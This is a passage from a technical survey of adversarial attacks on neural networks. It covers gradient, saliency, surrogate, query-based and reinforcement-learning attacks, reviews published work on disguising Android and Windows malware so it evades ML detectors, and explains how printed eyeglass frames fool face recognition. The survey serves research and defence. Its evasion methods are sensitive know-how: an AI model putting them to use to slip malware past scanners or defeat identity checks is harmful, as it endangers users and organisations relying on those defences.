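The sum is interference from the other patterns. It stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few patterns, but an attacker can activate many patterns slightly so that their interference adds up, just as small changes to many pixels add up in the linear argument.

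Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks generally became easier to fool as superposition increased. They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, so their evidence for that network is indirect. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between features alone. Attacks found by the usual gradient search pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

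*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) linked this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. In an artificial dataset with 30 strong and 70 weak features, a network trained on adversarial examples stopped representing all 70 weak features but kept the 30 strong ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large, which made the weak ones very easy to overwhelm.

Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no widely accepted explanation of why neural networks can be fooled. The proposed explanations are partly compatible, since a network may learn fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions. All the experiments used images or artificial data, so they do not show which cause matters most for malware or port scans. An attacker can fool a network without knowing the cause, as long as they know which changes to the input alter its score.

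### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument into the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input once:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss for one input x with correct label y, and θ is the list of weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it. The function sign() keeps only the sign of each slope, so every component of x changes by exactly ε unless its slope is zero. To get a particular wrong answer t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

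The one-neuron port-scan detector from the first section had weights of 2 and 3 and scored a source at 1.3. The fast gradient sign method lowers both features equally, and lowering each by 0.26 brings the score to zero, because 0.26 × (2 + 3) = 1.3. The smallest change by ordinary distance lowered them by 0.2 and 0.3. The results differ because the method limits the largest single change, while ordinary distance combines all the changes.

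The attacker must know the network's structure and all its weights. The computation takes one gradient, which is about as much work as processing one example during training. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10 photos, a smaller change produced an error rate of 87.15%.

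A single step can miss because the slopes change as the input moves. The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = Clip[x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x(k), y))]

Clip brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) credits this iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues. Researchers now usually call such attacks projected gradient descent, and often restart them from several random points near the original input. The attacker needs the same knowledge as for a single step but more computing. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and five restarts, or up to 250 gradients per image, and Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps. Bubeck and colleagues note that some networks trained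 to resist the one-step attack still fail against the iterated one.

Both methods fix the permitted change in advance. An attacker who wants the smallest change that works can minimise the size of the change and the remaining distance from success together:

minimise ‖r‖ + c · L(x + r, t)

where r is the change, L measures how far the network is from answering t, and c balances the two aims. This is the method of Carlini and Wagner, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe it. It costs more because the attacker has to search for a suitable c, and each value tried means another optimisation.

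### Changing only a few inputs

Gradient sign methods change nearly every feature of an input a little. That suits photos, but someone altering a program would usually prefer to change a few features completely and leave the rest alone. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed an attack that changes as few features as possible.

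A small change in input can sharply change a neural network's output. In one experiment, a tiny network was trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. It returned 0.11 for the inputs 1 and 0.37, but 0.95 for 1 and 0.43. The correct answer was 0 both times, since 0.37 and 0.43 both round to 0. The output rose sharply only in a narrow band of inputs, and its slopes showed where that band was.

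For a network with several classes, the attack computes the slope of every class output F(j) with respect to every input x(i). The resulting table of slopes is called the Jacobian. To move an input towards a target class t, the attacker gives each x(i) a saliency score:

S(i) = 0 if ∂F(t)/∂x(i) < 0 or Σ(j≠t) ∂F(j)/∂x(i) > 0

S(i) = ∂F(t)/∂x(i) · |Σ(j≠t) ∂F(j)/∂x(i)| otherwise

An input's score is high when increasing that input makes the target class t more likely and the other classes less likely. The attacker increases the input with the highest score, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network outputs t or the number of changes reaches a limit.

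Few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues chose pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others combined, and a second has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a score of 26.55.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" describes an attack on LeNet, a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The attack altered 30,000 images to try to make the network read each one as each of the nine other digits, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts took less than a second each and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. The attack set the chosen pixels to full intensity, which left visible specks, but people still read about 90% of the digits correctly when no more than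 about 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of the unaltered digits. A version that erased pixels instead of adding them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

The attacker needs the network's structure and weights but not its training data. The scores take more computation than a gradient sign step, and the amount grows with the number of input features, especially when the attacker compares pairs of them. But the attack changes far fewer features, so Papernot and colleagues expected it to be useful against malware detectors.

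### When a feature can only be 0 or 1

Many security features, such as whether an app requests a permission, have no intermediate values. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a program's calls to the operating system, where replacing a file-write call with a file-read call is not a small change in any useful sense and also alters what the program does.

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted the saliency method by replacing small steps with a greedy search. At each step the attacker looks only at features that are now 0 and that the program can gain without harm, and picks

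i = the allowed feature with the largest ∂F(harmless)/∂x(i)

The attacker sets that feature to 1, recomputes the slopes and chooses again. The search stops when the network classifies the program as harmless, when no remaining feature has a positive slope, or when it reaches a limit on additions, which Grosse and colleagues set at 20. The search only adds features, because removing one could break the program. In their experiments on Android malware, it fooled most of their networks on more than half of the samples.

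For a linear classifier, the greedy search finds the smallest possible number of additions, as in the table at the start of this section, but it may not do so for a neural network. The slope describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, but adding the feature changes its value from 0 to 1, and the network may respond quite differently to that larger change. The search can also miss two features that work only when added together.

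The greedy search is fast because it needs only three gradients to pick three features out of 1,000, rather than a test of all 166,167,000 possible combinations. The attacker still has to know the network's structure and weights.

Networks that read raw bytes or words turn each symbol into a list of numbers, and the gradient may point to a list that matches no symbol. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attack on text classifiers that handles this by choosing the real word whose numbers lie closest to the desired direction.

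### Borrowing the gradient from a surrogate

An attacker who does not have the target's weights can build or obtain a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples for it with any of these methods, and submit them to the target. The attack works if the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

Transfer can be very effective between similar networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve neural networks on the same digits with different random settings and combined their answers. Adversarial images made for one network gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, nearly as high as the 91.1% from images designed to fool the whole group.

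Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons why an input that fools one network often fools others. First, an altered input only has to move roughly in a direction that causes errors, and many directions do. Second, networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar functions, so they have such directions in common. The second reason also explains why models often give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the deep network, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

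Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to fragile patterns that different networks share. They trained five types of network on images altered to fool one network. Adversarial examples for that network most often fooled the types that had learned the most from these images. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks stored their patterns in more similar directions. By definition, the bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified hardly transfer, so a surrogate is of little use for finding them.

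A surrogate with training data and features similar to the target's should therefore give an attacker the best results. The attacker can build one by collecting labelled examples of the same kind as the target's, which requires no queries to the target. Grosse and colleagues mention another way, which is to submit inputs to the target and train the surrogate on the returned labels. This takes one query per example.

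Training the surrogate takes the most computation. A network that reads whole files, as MalConv does, can take a lot to train, but a small network with a few hundred features takes much less. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can compute any number of examples without contacting the target and needs one submission to test each.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target reports a score, the attacker can measure its slopes directly. The method ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, raises one input by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the scores:

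∂f/∂x(i) ≈ [f(x + h·e(i)) − f(x − h·e(i))] / 2h

where e(i) means a change in input i alone. The attacker then uses the estimated gradient as if it came from the network itself. Rosenberg and colleagues class such attacks as gray-box because they use the score, but under NIST's definition they are black-box.

Measuring each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for a digit image of 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries, and 50 steps take 78,400. Attackers can use fewer queries by measuring only some of the slopes before each step, but the steps are then less effective. Attackers need little computing power, since the target does most of the computation.

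This method also needs precise scores. Suppose an input has a weight of 0.01 and the attacker moves the input by 0.1 in each direction. The two scores differ by only 0.002, so a service that rounds its scores to two decimal places will usually hide the difference.

With yes-or-no features, the attacker can try each permitted addition and keep the one that lowers the score most. With 1,000 candidates, three rounds of this take 1,000 + 999 + 998 = 2,997 queries. If the classifier is linear, the first round is enough, because each feature's effect stays the same whatever else the attacker adds.

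### Searching with yes-or-no answers alone

Many detectors reveal only the class they assign to an input. A small change to an input far from the boundary between classes doesn't change the assigned class, so it gives the attacker no information. The attacker therefore has to find the boundary first.

With images, an attacker can easily find a point where the classifier's verdict changes. The attacker takes one image that the classifier flags and another that it passes, blends them equally and submits the result. The verdict shows which half of the line between the two images contains such a point. Each further query halves the segment left to search, so ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the line.

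Once there, the attacker can estimate the direction of the gradient from many small random changes u(1), …, u(N):

g = [a(1)·u(1) + … + a(N)·u(N)] / N

where a(k) is +1 if the classifier flags the changed input and −1 if it passes it. Random changes that lead to a flag tend to point towards the malicious side, so their average does too. The attacker uses g to slide along the boundary towards the original input, finds the boundary again and repeats.

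The number of queries grows with the number of inputs n. If the boundary is flat, a step along g moves the score by a fraction of what the same step along the true gradient would achieve, roughly

1 / √(1 + πn / 2N)

For a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 random changes give a direction about 62% as effective as the true gradient, and 100 give one about 24% as effective. Twenty rounds, each with 1,000 random changes and ten queries to find the boundary, would take 20,200 queries. A curved or irregular boundary could require more.

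Files are harder to attack this way because averaging two programs does not produce a working program. The attacker has to test complete changes, and most of the verdicts will be the same, so the attacker learns little from them.

### Learning a method that can be reused

Each of these searches must be repeated for every new input, so an attacker with many files to disguise would prefer to do most of the work once.

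The same change can sometimes fool a network on many inputs, because the direction of a change matters more than the exact starting point, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. Bubeck and colleagues proved that random two-layer networks with max(0, …) neurons have such a universal direction.

Reinforcement learning produces a more flexible tool. The attacker trains a second program, the policy, which looks at the current version of an input and chooses one change from a list. It receives a reward r when the target gives the desired answer, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected total

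E[r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …]

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one. The policy needs no gradient from the target. Its list can also be limited to changes that keep a file working, which avoids the problem of computing feature values that no real program could have.

Training takes many queries. If the attacker practises on 10,000 files, allows ten changes to each and queries after every change, training takes up to 100,000 queries. The trained policy then needs at most ten queries for a new file, compared with 2,997 for the search that tries every feature, so training reduces the total number of queries after about 34 new files. These figures are invented, and the real number of queries depends on how often the untrained policy succeeds by luck. If it almost never does, it receives few rewards and learns slowly.

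Rosenberg and colleagues list another reusable tool, the generative adversarial network. It consists of two neural networks trained in turn: a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that distinguishes them from real ones. An attacker trains the generator to produce samples that the detector accepts, and can then use it to produce new ones with little computation. Like a policy, the generator is trained against a particular detector, so the attacker may have to retrain it if that detector is updated.

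## Malware classifiers: changing a program without breaking it

An altered malicious program still has to run and do its work, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files, whereas an altered photo only has to look right to a person. Attackers therefore look for changes that alter the classifier's score without affecting what the program does. They have many options. For example, they can make an app request a permission it never uses, add bytes that the computer never loads, or insert instructions that cancel each other out.

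### Extra features in Android apps

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues made one of the earliest attacks of this kind on neural networks. They knew of no mature public malware detector that used a neural network, so they trained their own networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They represented each app as a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera or contains a certain web address. An average app has only 48 of these features.

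The attack used the greedy search described in the previous section and could add only features that an app declares in its manifest. This file lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, and adding a line to it does not interfere with the code. The attack was limited to 20 additions, so an average app would still have an unremarkable number of features.

One of the networks, with two layers of 200 neurons, classified 98.4% of the apps correctly. Calling every app harmless would be 95.7% accurate but catch no malware, whereas this network caught 91.3% of the malware and wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the harmless apps. The attack got 63% of the detected malware past the network, with an average of about 13 additions per app. Including the malware that the network had already missed, about two thirds of the malicious apps would get through.

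Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks, which differed in size and in the share of malware among their training examples. The attack misled 25 of them on 60 to 80% of the malware. Across all 35, the rate ranged from 35% to 84% (the paper's introduction gives the maximum as 85%). The attack made an average of 11 to 18 additions to each program, depending on the network. A network's size did not reliably predict how well it resisted. For example, a network with two layers of ten neurons classified 56% of the altered malware as harmless when 40% of its training examples were malicious, and 84% when half of them were.

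### When no program matches the feature list

Grosse and colleagues measured these rates on altered feature lists rather than on rebuilt apps. Rebuilding an app to match an altered list is easy for manifest features, because each addition takes one line, but much harder for most other features. A feature extractor discards most of a program and keeps a list of measurements, so many different programs share the same list and some lists match no program. An attacker may therefore compute the ideal list but have no way to build a program that produces it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

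Let z be the original program, φ the feature extractor and x = φ(z) the program's feature list. The attacker computes a change d that would fool the classifier, then makes a series of edits T to the program. The edited program has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + d + η

where η stands for side effects. Adding a call to a system function, for example, may require valid arguments and other supporting code, all of which can switch on further features. In the previous section's example of a linear detector, three harmless features lowered a file's score from 2.0 to −0.4. If the code that supplied them also brought in a feature with a weight of +0.6, the score would be 0.2 and the detector would still flag the file. Side effects can also work in the attacker's favour, but the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance. Images don't have this problem, because an attacker can set each pixel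 independently.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no permitted change to a program's feature list fools the classifier, no permitted change to the program will either. They also proved that if some permitted change to the feature list does fool the classifier, so will some permitted change to the program, provided the attacker can produce every permitted feature list by editing the program. Without that assumption, a successful attack on feature lists shows only that an attack using a real program may be possible.

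To judge whether an attack is realistic, Pierazzi and colleagues ask its designers to state four conditions:

- Available changes: what the attacker can do to the program. Many attacks on malware classifiers only add code.
- Preserved behaviour: which tests the altered program must pass. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests or on edits that are safe by design.
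- Plausibility: whether an analyst who inspects the program would take it for an ordinary one.
- Survival of preprocessing: whether the change remains after the defender has cleaned the file, for example by removing code that never runs.

Grosse and colleagues' attack preserves the app's behaviour but only weakly meets the last condition. A defender could compare the permissions the app requests with those its code uses, and discard any unused ones before classification.

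Pierazzi and colleagues designed an Android attack to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of working code from harmless apps, along with whatever each piece needs to be valid, and inserts them into the malicious app. A test that always fails keeps the new code from running, but analysis software cannot easily determine that it always fails. The attack records the features each piece would add, including side effects, before choosing the pieces that should lower the malware score most.

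The attack targeted the linear support vector machine used in DREBIN and a hardened version of it, neither of which is a neural network, and the attacker knew everything about both. The data came from about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app it managed to process, a 100% success rate that excludes the apps on which the code-editing tool failed. Editing usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which would reveal a badly damaged app but does not test every function.

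The attack had to change more features to fool the hardened classifier than the ordinary one, but the apps altered to fool each were similar in size and other overall statistics. A single piece of copied code can add many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The limit of 20 changed features that Grosse and colleagues set has the same weakness.

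A malware author could instead hide the whole program by packing it, or compressing it inside another program that unpacks it when run. This requires no knowledge of the classifier. But Pierazzi and colleagues point out that antivirus companies often treat packing as a sign of malware, which gives attackers a reason to prefer less conspicuous changes.

### Bytes that never run

The inverse mapping is much easier when the network reads raw bytes, because the attacker can write any byte value into the file. The attacker still has to find bytes that do not affect the program. Windows follows the file's header when it loads a program and ignores any data the header does not refer to.

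In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues attacked MalConv, Raff and colleagues' raw-byte network, by adding up to 10,000 bytes after the end of each malicious program. This was at most 1% of the million bytes that their version of MalConv read. MalConv represents each byte as a set of learned numbers. The attack computed the gradient for these numbers to find the direction in which to change them, then chose a real byte whose numbers were close to that direction. It revised every added byte up to 20 times. About 60% of the 200 malicious files evaded the network, whereas adding random bytes was not effective.

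MalConv's design helps explain why bytes added at the end of a file can outweigh code they don't change. Each filter keeps only its strongest response in the file, so added bytes cannot erase a filter's response to a malicious passage, but they can trigger a strong response in a filter associated with harmless files. For example, a network might have one filter of each kind and compute its score by subtracting the harmless filter's strongest response from the malicious filter's. If those responses are 1 and 4, the score is 3. Adding bytes that raise the harmless filter's strongest response to 5 lowers the score to 4 − 5 = −1, although the malicious passage is still there.

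Kolosnjaji and colleagues had only 13,195 files and trained on half of them. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) examined how much the amount of training data matters. They compared three MalConv networks, one trained on 12.5 million files, and attacked each with 400 malicious files it had detected. The table shows the share of files that evaded each network after 10,000 bytes were added.

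| Added bytes | About 8,600 training files | 900,000 training files | 12.5 million training files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from harmless programs | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Computed with one gradient step | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was by far the easiest to fool with computed bytes. Suciu and colleagues suggest that it had learned more about byte sequences, which made a single gradient more informative. But more data protected the network against bytes copied from harmless programs. The network with few training files had probably memorised particular harmless passages, so copies of them sometimes fooled it.

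Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce the 60% result. None of the files they made with their own version of Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack evaded detection, and some bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling. Their networks also differed from the earlier one, marking the empty space after a file with a special symbol instead of zeros. In *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), however, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues found the attack quite effective against a MalConv network trained on a public dataset. Their team included members of both earlier groups. Added bytes can fool MalConv, but the success rate depends heavily on how researchers build and train the network and compute the bytes.

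Appending has practical limits too. MalConv reads at most two million bytes, and 13% of the malware in Suciu and colleagues' sample was already longer than that, so appending bytes to those files would have no effect. The beginning of a file also affects the network's output more than the end. Suciu and colleagues therefore tried changing the unused gaps that compilers leave between parts of a file. Changing about 1,000 bytes there evaded the network trained on the most data 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for the same number of bytes at the end. The gaps are small, though, and the success rate never exceeded 28%.

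The attacks that computed their bytes from a gradient required the network's weights. Suciu and colleagues tested files made this way for one MalConv network on a second one trained on different data, and at most 2 of 400 evaded it. Single-step attacks on images often transfer between networks, so image results are a poor guide to whether attacks on malware classifiers will transfer.

Demetrio and colleagues compared a wider range of attacks on five neural networks and a tree model. Four of the networks, all except MalConv, read only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and are sensitive to where patterns occur. Adding bytes at the end of a file had little effect on these four, because the new bytes often fell outside the part that the network read. Attacks near the beginning worked much better. They moved some of the original content to make room for new bytes, which also displaced patterns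 that the networks had learned to detect in particular places. The changes amounted to about 2% of the bytes that the networks read. The test used only 104 malicious files, so its exact success rates are less reliable than its findings about which attacks work.

One of these attacks failed against MalConv when it used the gradient to choose its changes, because the gradient was almost zero at the bytes it could alter. The same kind of change succeeded when the attacker ignored the gradient and submitted up to 3,000 variants per file, repeatedly combining and randomly altering those with the lowest malware scores. Larger changes may work even where the gradient is near zero, because the gradient only measures the effect of tiny ones.

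None of the attacks that Demetrio and colleagues made for the neural networks worked on the tree model, and only one of the attacks that queried it directly succeeded. That attack added content from harmless programs. The model uses 2,381 hand-designed features, including the system functions a program imports, and the altered bytes affected few of them. A neural network with the same features might also have resisted these attacks, so the experiment does not show that trees are inherently safer than neural networks.

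### Code that runs but changes nothing

Bytes that the computer never loads are easy to spot. Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledged that a defender could find the bytes they added by inspecting the file's header. Some attacks avoid this weakness by adding code that the program runs.

*PhantomCall* (2026) attacks Windows malware detectors by inserting functions with no lasting effect into a program. The altered program still performs each original step but calls some of the new functions along the way. This changes both the bytes of the file and its function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The researchers attacked three neural detectors, MalConv and two graph neural networks that take call graphs as input. The attacker could not see inside the detectors but used their malware scores to choose the next change.

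The best version of the attack succeeded in 85 to 100% of cases, depending on the target and its threshold. For MalConv and one of the graph networks, most successes required a change at only one place in the program. The other graph network was much harder to shift because it averages over all the functions in a program. If a program has N functions and the attacker adds k new ones, the average moves only a fraction

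k / (N + k)

of the way towards the new functions. In a program with 300 functions, three additions would move it 1% of the way, and 3,000 would move it 91%. The researchers accordingly added a few functions at each chosen place for the first two detectors and thousands for the third. Earlier attacks had succeeded against this third detector less than 2% of the time.

When run in an isolated environment, 86 to 97% of the altered files that evaded detection kept their malicious behaviour. If the same detector had the lowest rates for both evasion and keeping malicious behaviour, about 73% of attempts against it would produce working malware that evaded it. Simple rules that looked for unnatural structure caught every altered file, but they also flagged 9.5 to 17.4% of harmless files, far too many for a scanner that blocks files automatically.

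Other detectors run a suspicious program in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and classify what it does. Their input is often the sequence of calls that the program makes to the operating system. An attacker cannot fool them with unused bytes or code that never runs, because neither appears in the recorded behavior. The attacker can add calls that have no useful effect, but deleting or replacing the original ones would usually break the malware.

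The same program may also behave differently each time it runs, so added calls that get one recording past the detector may fail on the next. In an earlier attack on this kind of detector, Rosenberg and others (2018) counted an altered call sequence as a success without running the modified program again. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) counted only programs that still evaded detection when the sandbox ran them again. Its attack runs the original malware several times, then either bases its changes on the longest recording or looks for changes that work on several recordings at once.

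The attack targeted two recurrent neural networks, which are designed for sequences. It uses the gradient to find where in the sequence an extra call would have the most effect, and then to choose the call. The position matters because a call that means little on its own can break up a pattern that the network associates with malware. On average, 27 extra calls were enough to change the classification. In the best case, 99% of altered programs still evaded detection when the sandbox ran them again, and 89% of altered programs kept their original behaviour. If both figures describe the same programs, between 88% and 89% of them evaded the detector and still worked. Digregorio and colleagues tested the attack both with knowledge of the target's weights and with only a surrogate, and called their evaluation preliminary.

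### A reusable attack with yes-or-no answers

The most successful attacks so far need the target's weights, its scores or a surrogate model that resembles it, and most start from scratch on each file. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that can disguise many different apps and needs only a yes-or-no answer from the target. Like the policies in the previous section, it is trained by reinforcement learning to choose one change after another, but it also decides when to submit the altered app to the detector.

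The available changes are pieces of code from harmless Android apps, like those Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted. The attacker trains the policy against a surrogate. The policy earns points for a successful evasion equal to the maximum number of steps allowed in an attempt, and loses one point for each piece it adds and each submission that is rejected. It therefore learns to succeed with few changes and submissions. Against the real target, it can submit each app up to 20 times.

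McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors with three feature lists, of 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features. They trained each combination once on apps from each of two years, which gave 42 versions, and used every version both as a surrogate and as a target, for 42 × 42 = 1,764 pairs. They always trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of apps. The researchers attacked only malware that all seven detectors caught in its original form.

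Across all pairs, the policy evaded the target with 78.8% of the malware, using an average of 7.4 submissions per app. The next best method, the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, reached 65.2% under the same rules. Adding pieces of harmless code at random reached 59.4%, three quarters of the policy's rate, so much of the danger comes from the harmless code itself and repeated attempts, without any learning.

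The 78.8% figure combines neural and non-neural targets. The next table separates them for the easiest case, in which the surrogate and target were the same type of detector, used the same features, and differed only in the apps they were trained on.

| Target | Neural network? | Learned policy | Greedy attack | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | No | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
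| Hardened support vector machine | No | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | No | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | Yes | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | Yes | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| HCC | Yes | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | Yes | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |

The policy's average success rate was 96.3% against the four neural networks and 96.9% against the other three detectors, so neural networks were not noticeably easier to fool. The detectors differed much more in how well they resisted the weaker attacks. DRMD, a neural network itself trained by reinforcement learning, blocked most apps altered by the greedy attack but few of those altered by the policy, so testing it with the greedy attack alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

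An attacker could also use the policy to disguise apps against the surrogate and then send them to the target, but this worked much less well than using the policy directly on the target.

| How the surrogate differed from the target | Policy used on the target | Finished apps sent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
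| Feature list | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Type, feature list and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average over all pairs | 78.8% | 43.3% |

A finished app has just enough harmless code to cross the surrogate's boundary between malicious and harmless. If the target's boundary lies slightly farther away, the target still detects the app as malicious. The policy can then add another piece of code and try again. It has also learned which pieces tend to make many different apps look harmless, and those pieces remain useful when the boundary moves. A different feature list makes evasion harder than a different type of detector does, because some of the pieces the policy has learned to add may not affect any feature the target measures.

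The comparison is somewhat uneven because a finished app gets one submission and the policy gets up to 20. On average, the policy needed about three submissions to overtake the finished apps. Random additions, which also had 20 submissions, succeeded 16 percentage points more often than finished apps, and the learned policy did 19 points better than random additions. Roughly half of the policy's advantage therefore seems to come from repeated attempts, and the rest from what it has learned. A detector that limited how often someone could submit similar files would remove part of this advantage.

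McFadden and colleagues calculated the success rate from the known effect of each piece of code on the feature lists, instead of rebuilding and running every altered app. The code comes from real apps, so the changes are more realistic than arbitrary edits to a feature list. But side effects can vary between apps, and some altered apps might fail to build or run, so the success rate for working malware could be lower.

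The attack also succeeded more often when the malware was newer relative to the detector's training data. Its average success rate was 70.0% on malware from the same year as the training data and 78.7% on malware from the following year, as in the main test. It rose to 89.4% on malware from two years after the training data and 95.4% on malware from three years after. The detectors had caught all of these apps before the attack altered them.

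## Face recognition: impersonating someone or going unrecognised

A person in front of a camera has far less control over the input than a malware author does, but researchers have still fooled face recognition networks with printed glasses, face paint and patterns on a phone screen. Some of these attacks aim at dodging, where the system fails to recognise the attacker, and others at impersonation, where it mistakes the attacker for a specific other person.

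### How a face becomes a match

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the steps of a typical system. A detector finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face into a standard position. For Google's FaceNet, this step raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%. Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, and a simple program compares it with the embeddings stored when people enrolled.

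Many recent systems scale every embedding to length 1 and compare two of them by cosine distance, which Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, define as

distance(x, y) = 1 − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)

The system declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. The part in brackets is the cosine similarity, and some systems instead require it to be above a threshold, which is equivalent.

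Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, the system stores (1, 0, 0) for Ana and (0, 1, 0) for Ben, and the threshold is 0.4. The table shows four photos of Ana.

| Photo of Ana | Embedding | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | Ana |
| Dodging | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.52 | 0.64 | Nobody |
| Impersonating Ben | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | 0.52 | 0.20 | Ben |
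| Halfway between the two | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.29 | 0.29 | Both |

A photo that successfully impersonates someone may still fail to dodge recognition. Dodging requires a distance to Ana above the threshold, while impersonation requires a distance to Ben below it. The halfway photo would pass as Ben if Ana claimed to be him, but the system would still recognise her as Ana.

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because the attacker has to reach one small region of the embedding space, while a dodger only has to leave one. If the system accepts one stranger in 10,000, only about one face in 10,000 falls within Ben's region by chance. A stricter threshold shrinks that region but makes dodging easier. With a threshold of 0.15, Ana's impersonation of Ben would fail, but a much smaller change to the ordinary photo would be enough for dodging. When a system searches a gallery and reports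 the closest person, an impersonator must also be closer to the target than to everyone else.

### Printed eyeglass frames

In the best-known wearable attack, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a camera. They knew the structure and weights of the neural networks they attacked. They changed only the input to the trained networks and planted no trigger in the training data.

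Parkhi and colleagues built a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. Sharif and colleagues adapted it into two smaller networks that recognised 10 and 143 people, including the researchers. All three networks gave a probability for each known person instead of comparing embeddings, so a dodge succeeded when someone else had the highest probability.

The researchers first altered digital photos. When they could change the whole face, every dodging and impersonation attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 colour levels per pixel. But nobody could wear such a pattern, and printing and scanning it changed the pixels by far more, 22.9 levels on average. The researchers therefore limited the changes to a pair of glasses frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed larger changes there.

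To find a pattern r that makes the network see the target person t, they solved

minimise over r: Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the last two terms. The first term sums how far the output of the network f is from t over many photos x of the attacker, so that one pattern works despite small changes in pose and expression. For dodging, this term becomes −Σ loss(f(x + r), c), where c is the attacker's own identity.

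TV, or total variation, keeps the colours smooth:

TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))²]

where r(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. The sum is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Cameras reproduce such differences poorly, and a smooth pattern also looks more natural.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a pixel of colour c it is

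NPS(c) = |c − p₁| · |c − p₂| · … · |c − pₘ|

where p₁ to pₘ are printable colours. The product is zero if c is one of them and small if c is close to one. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. The researchers found the printable colours by printing a palette and photographing it.

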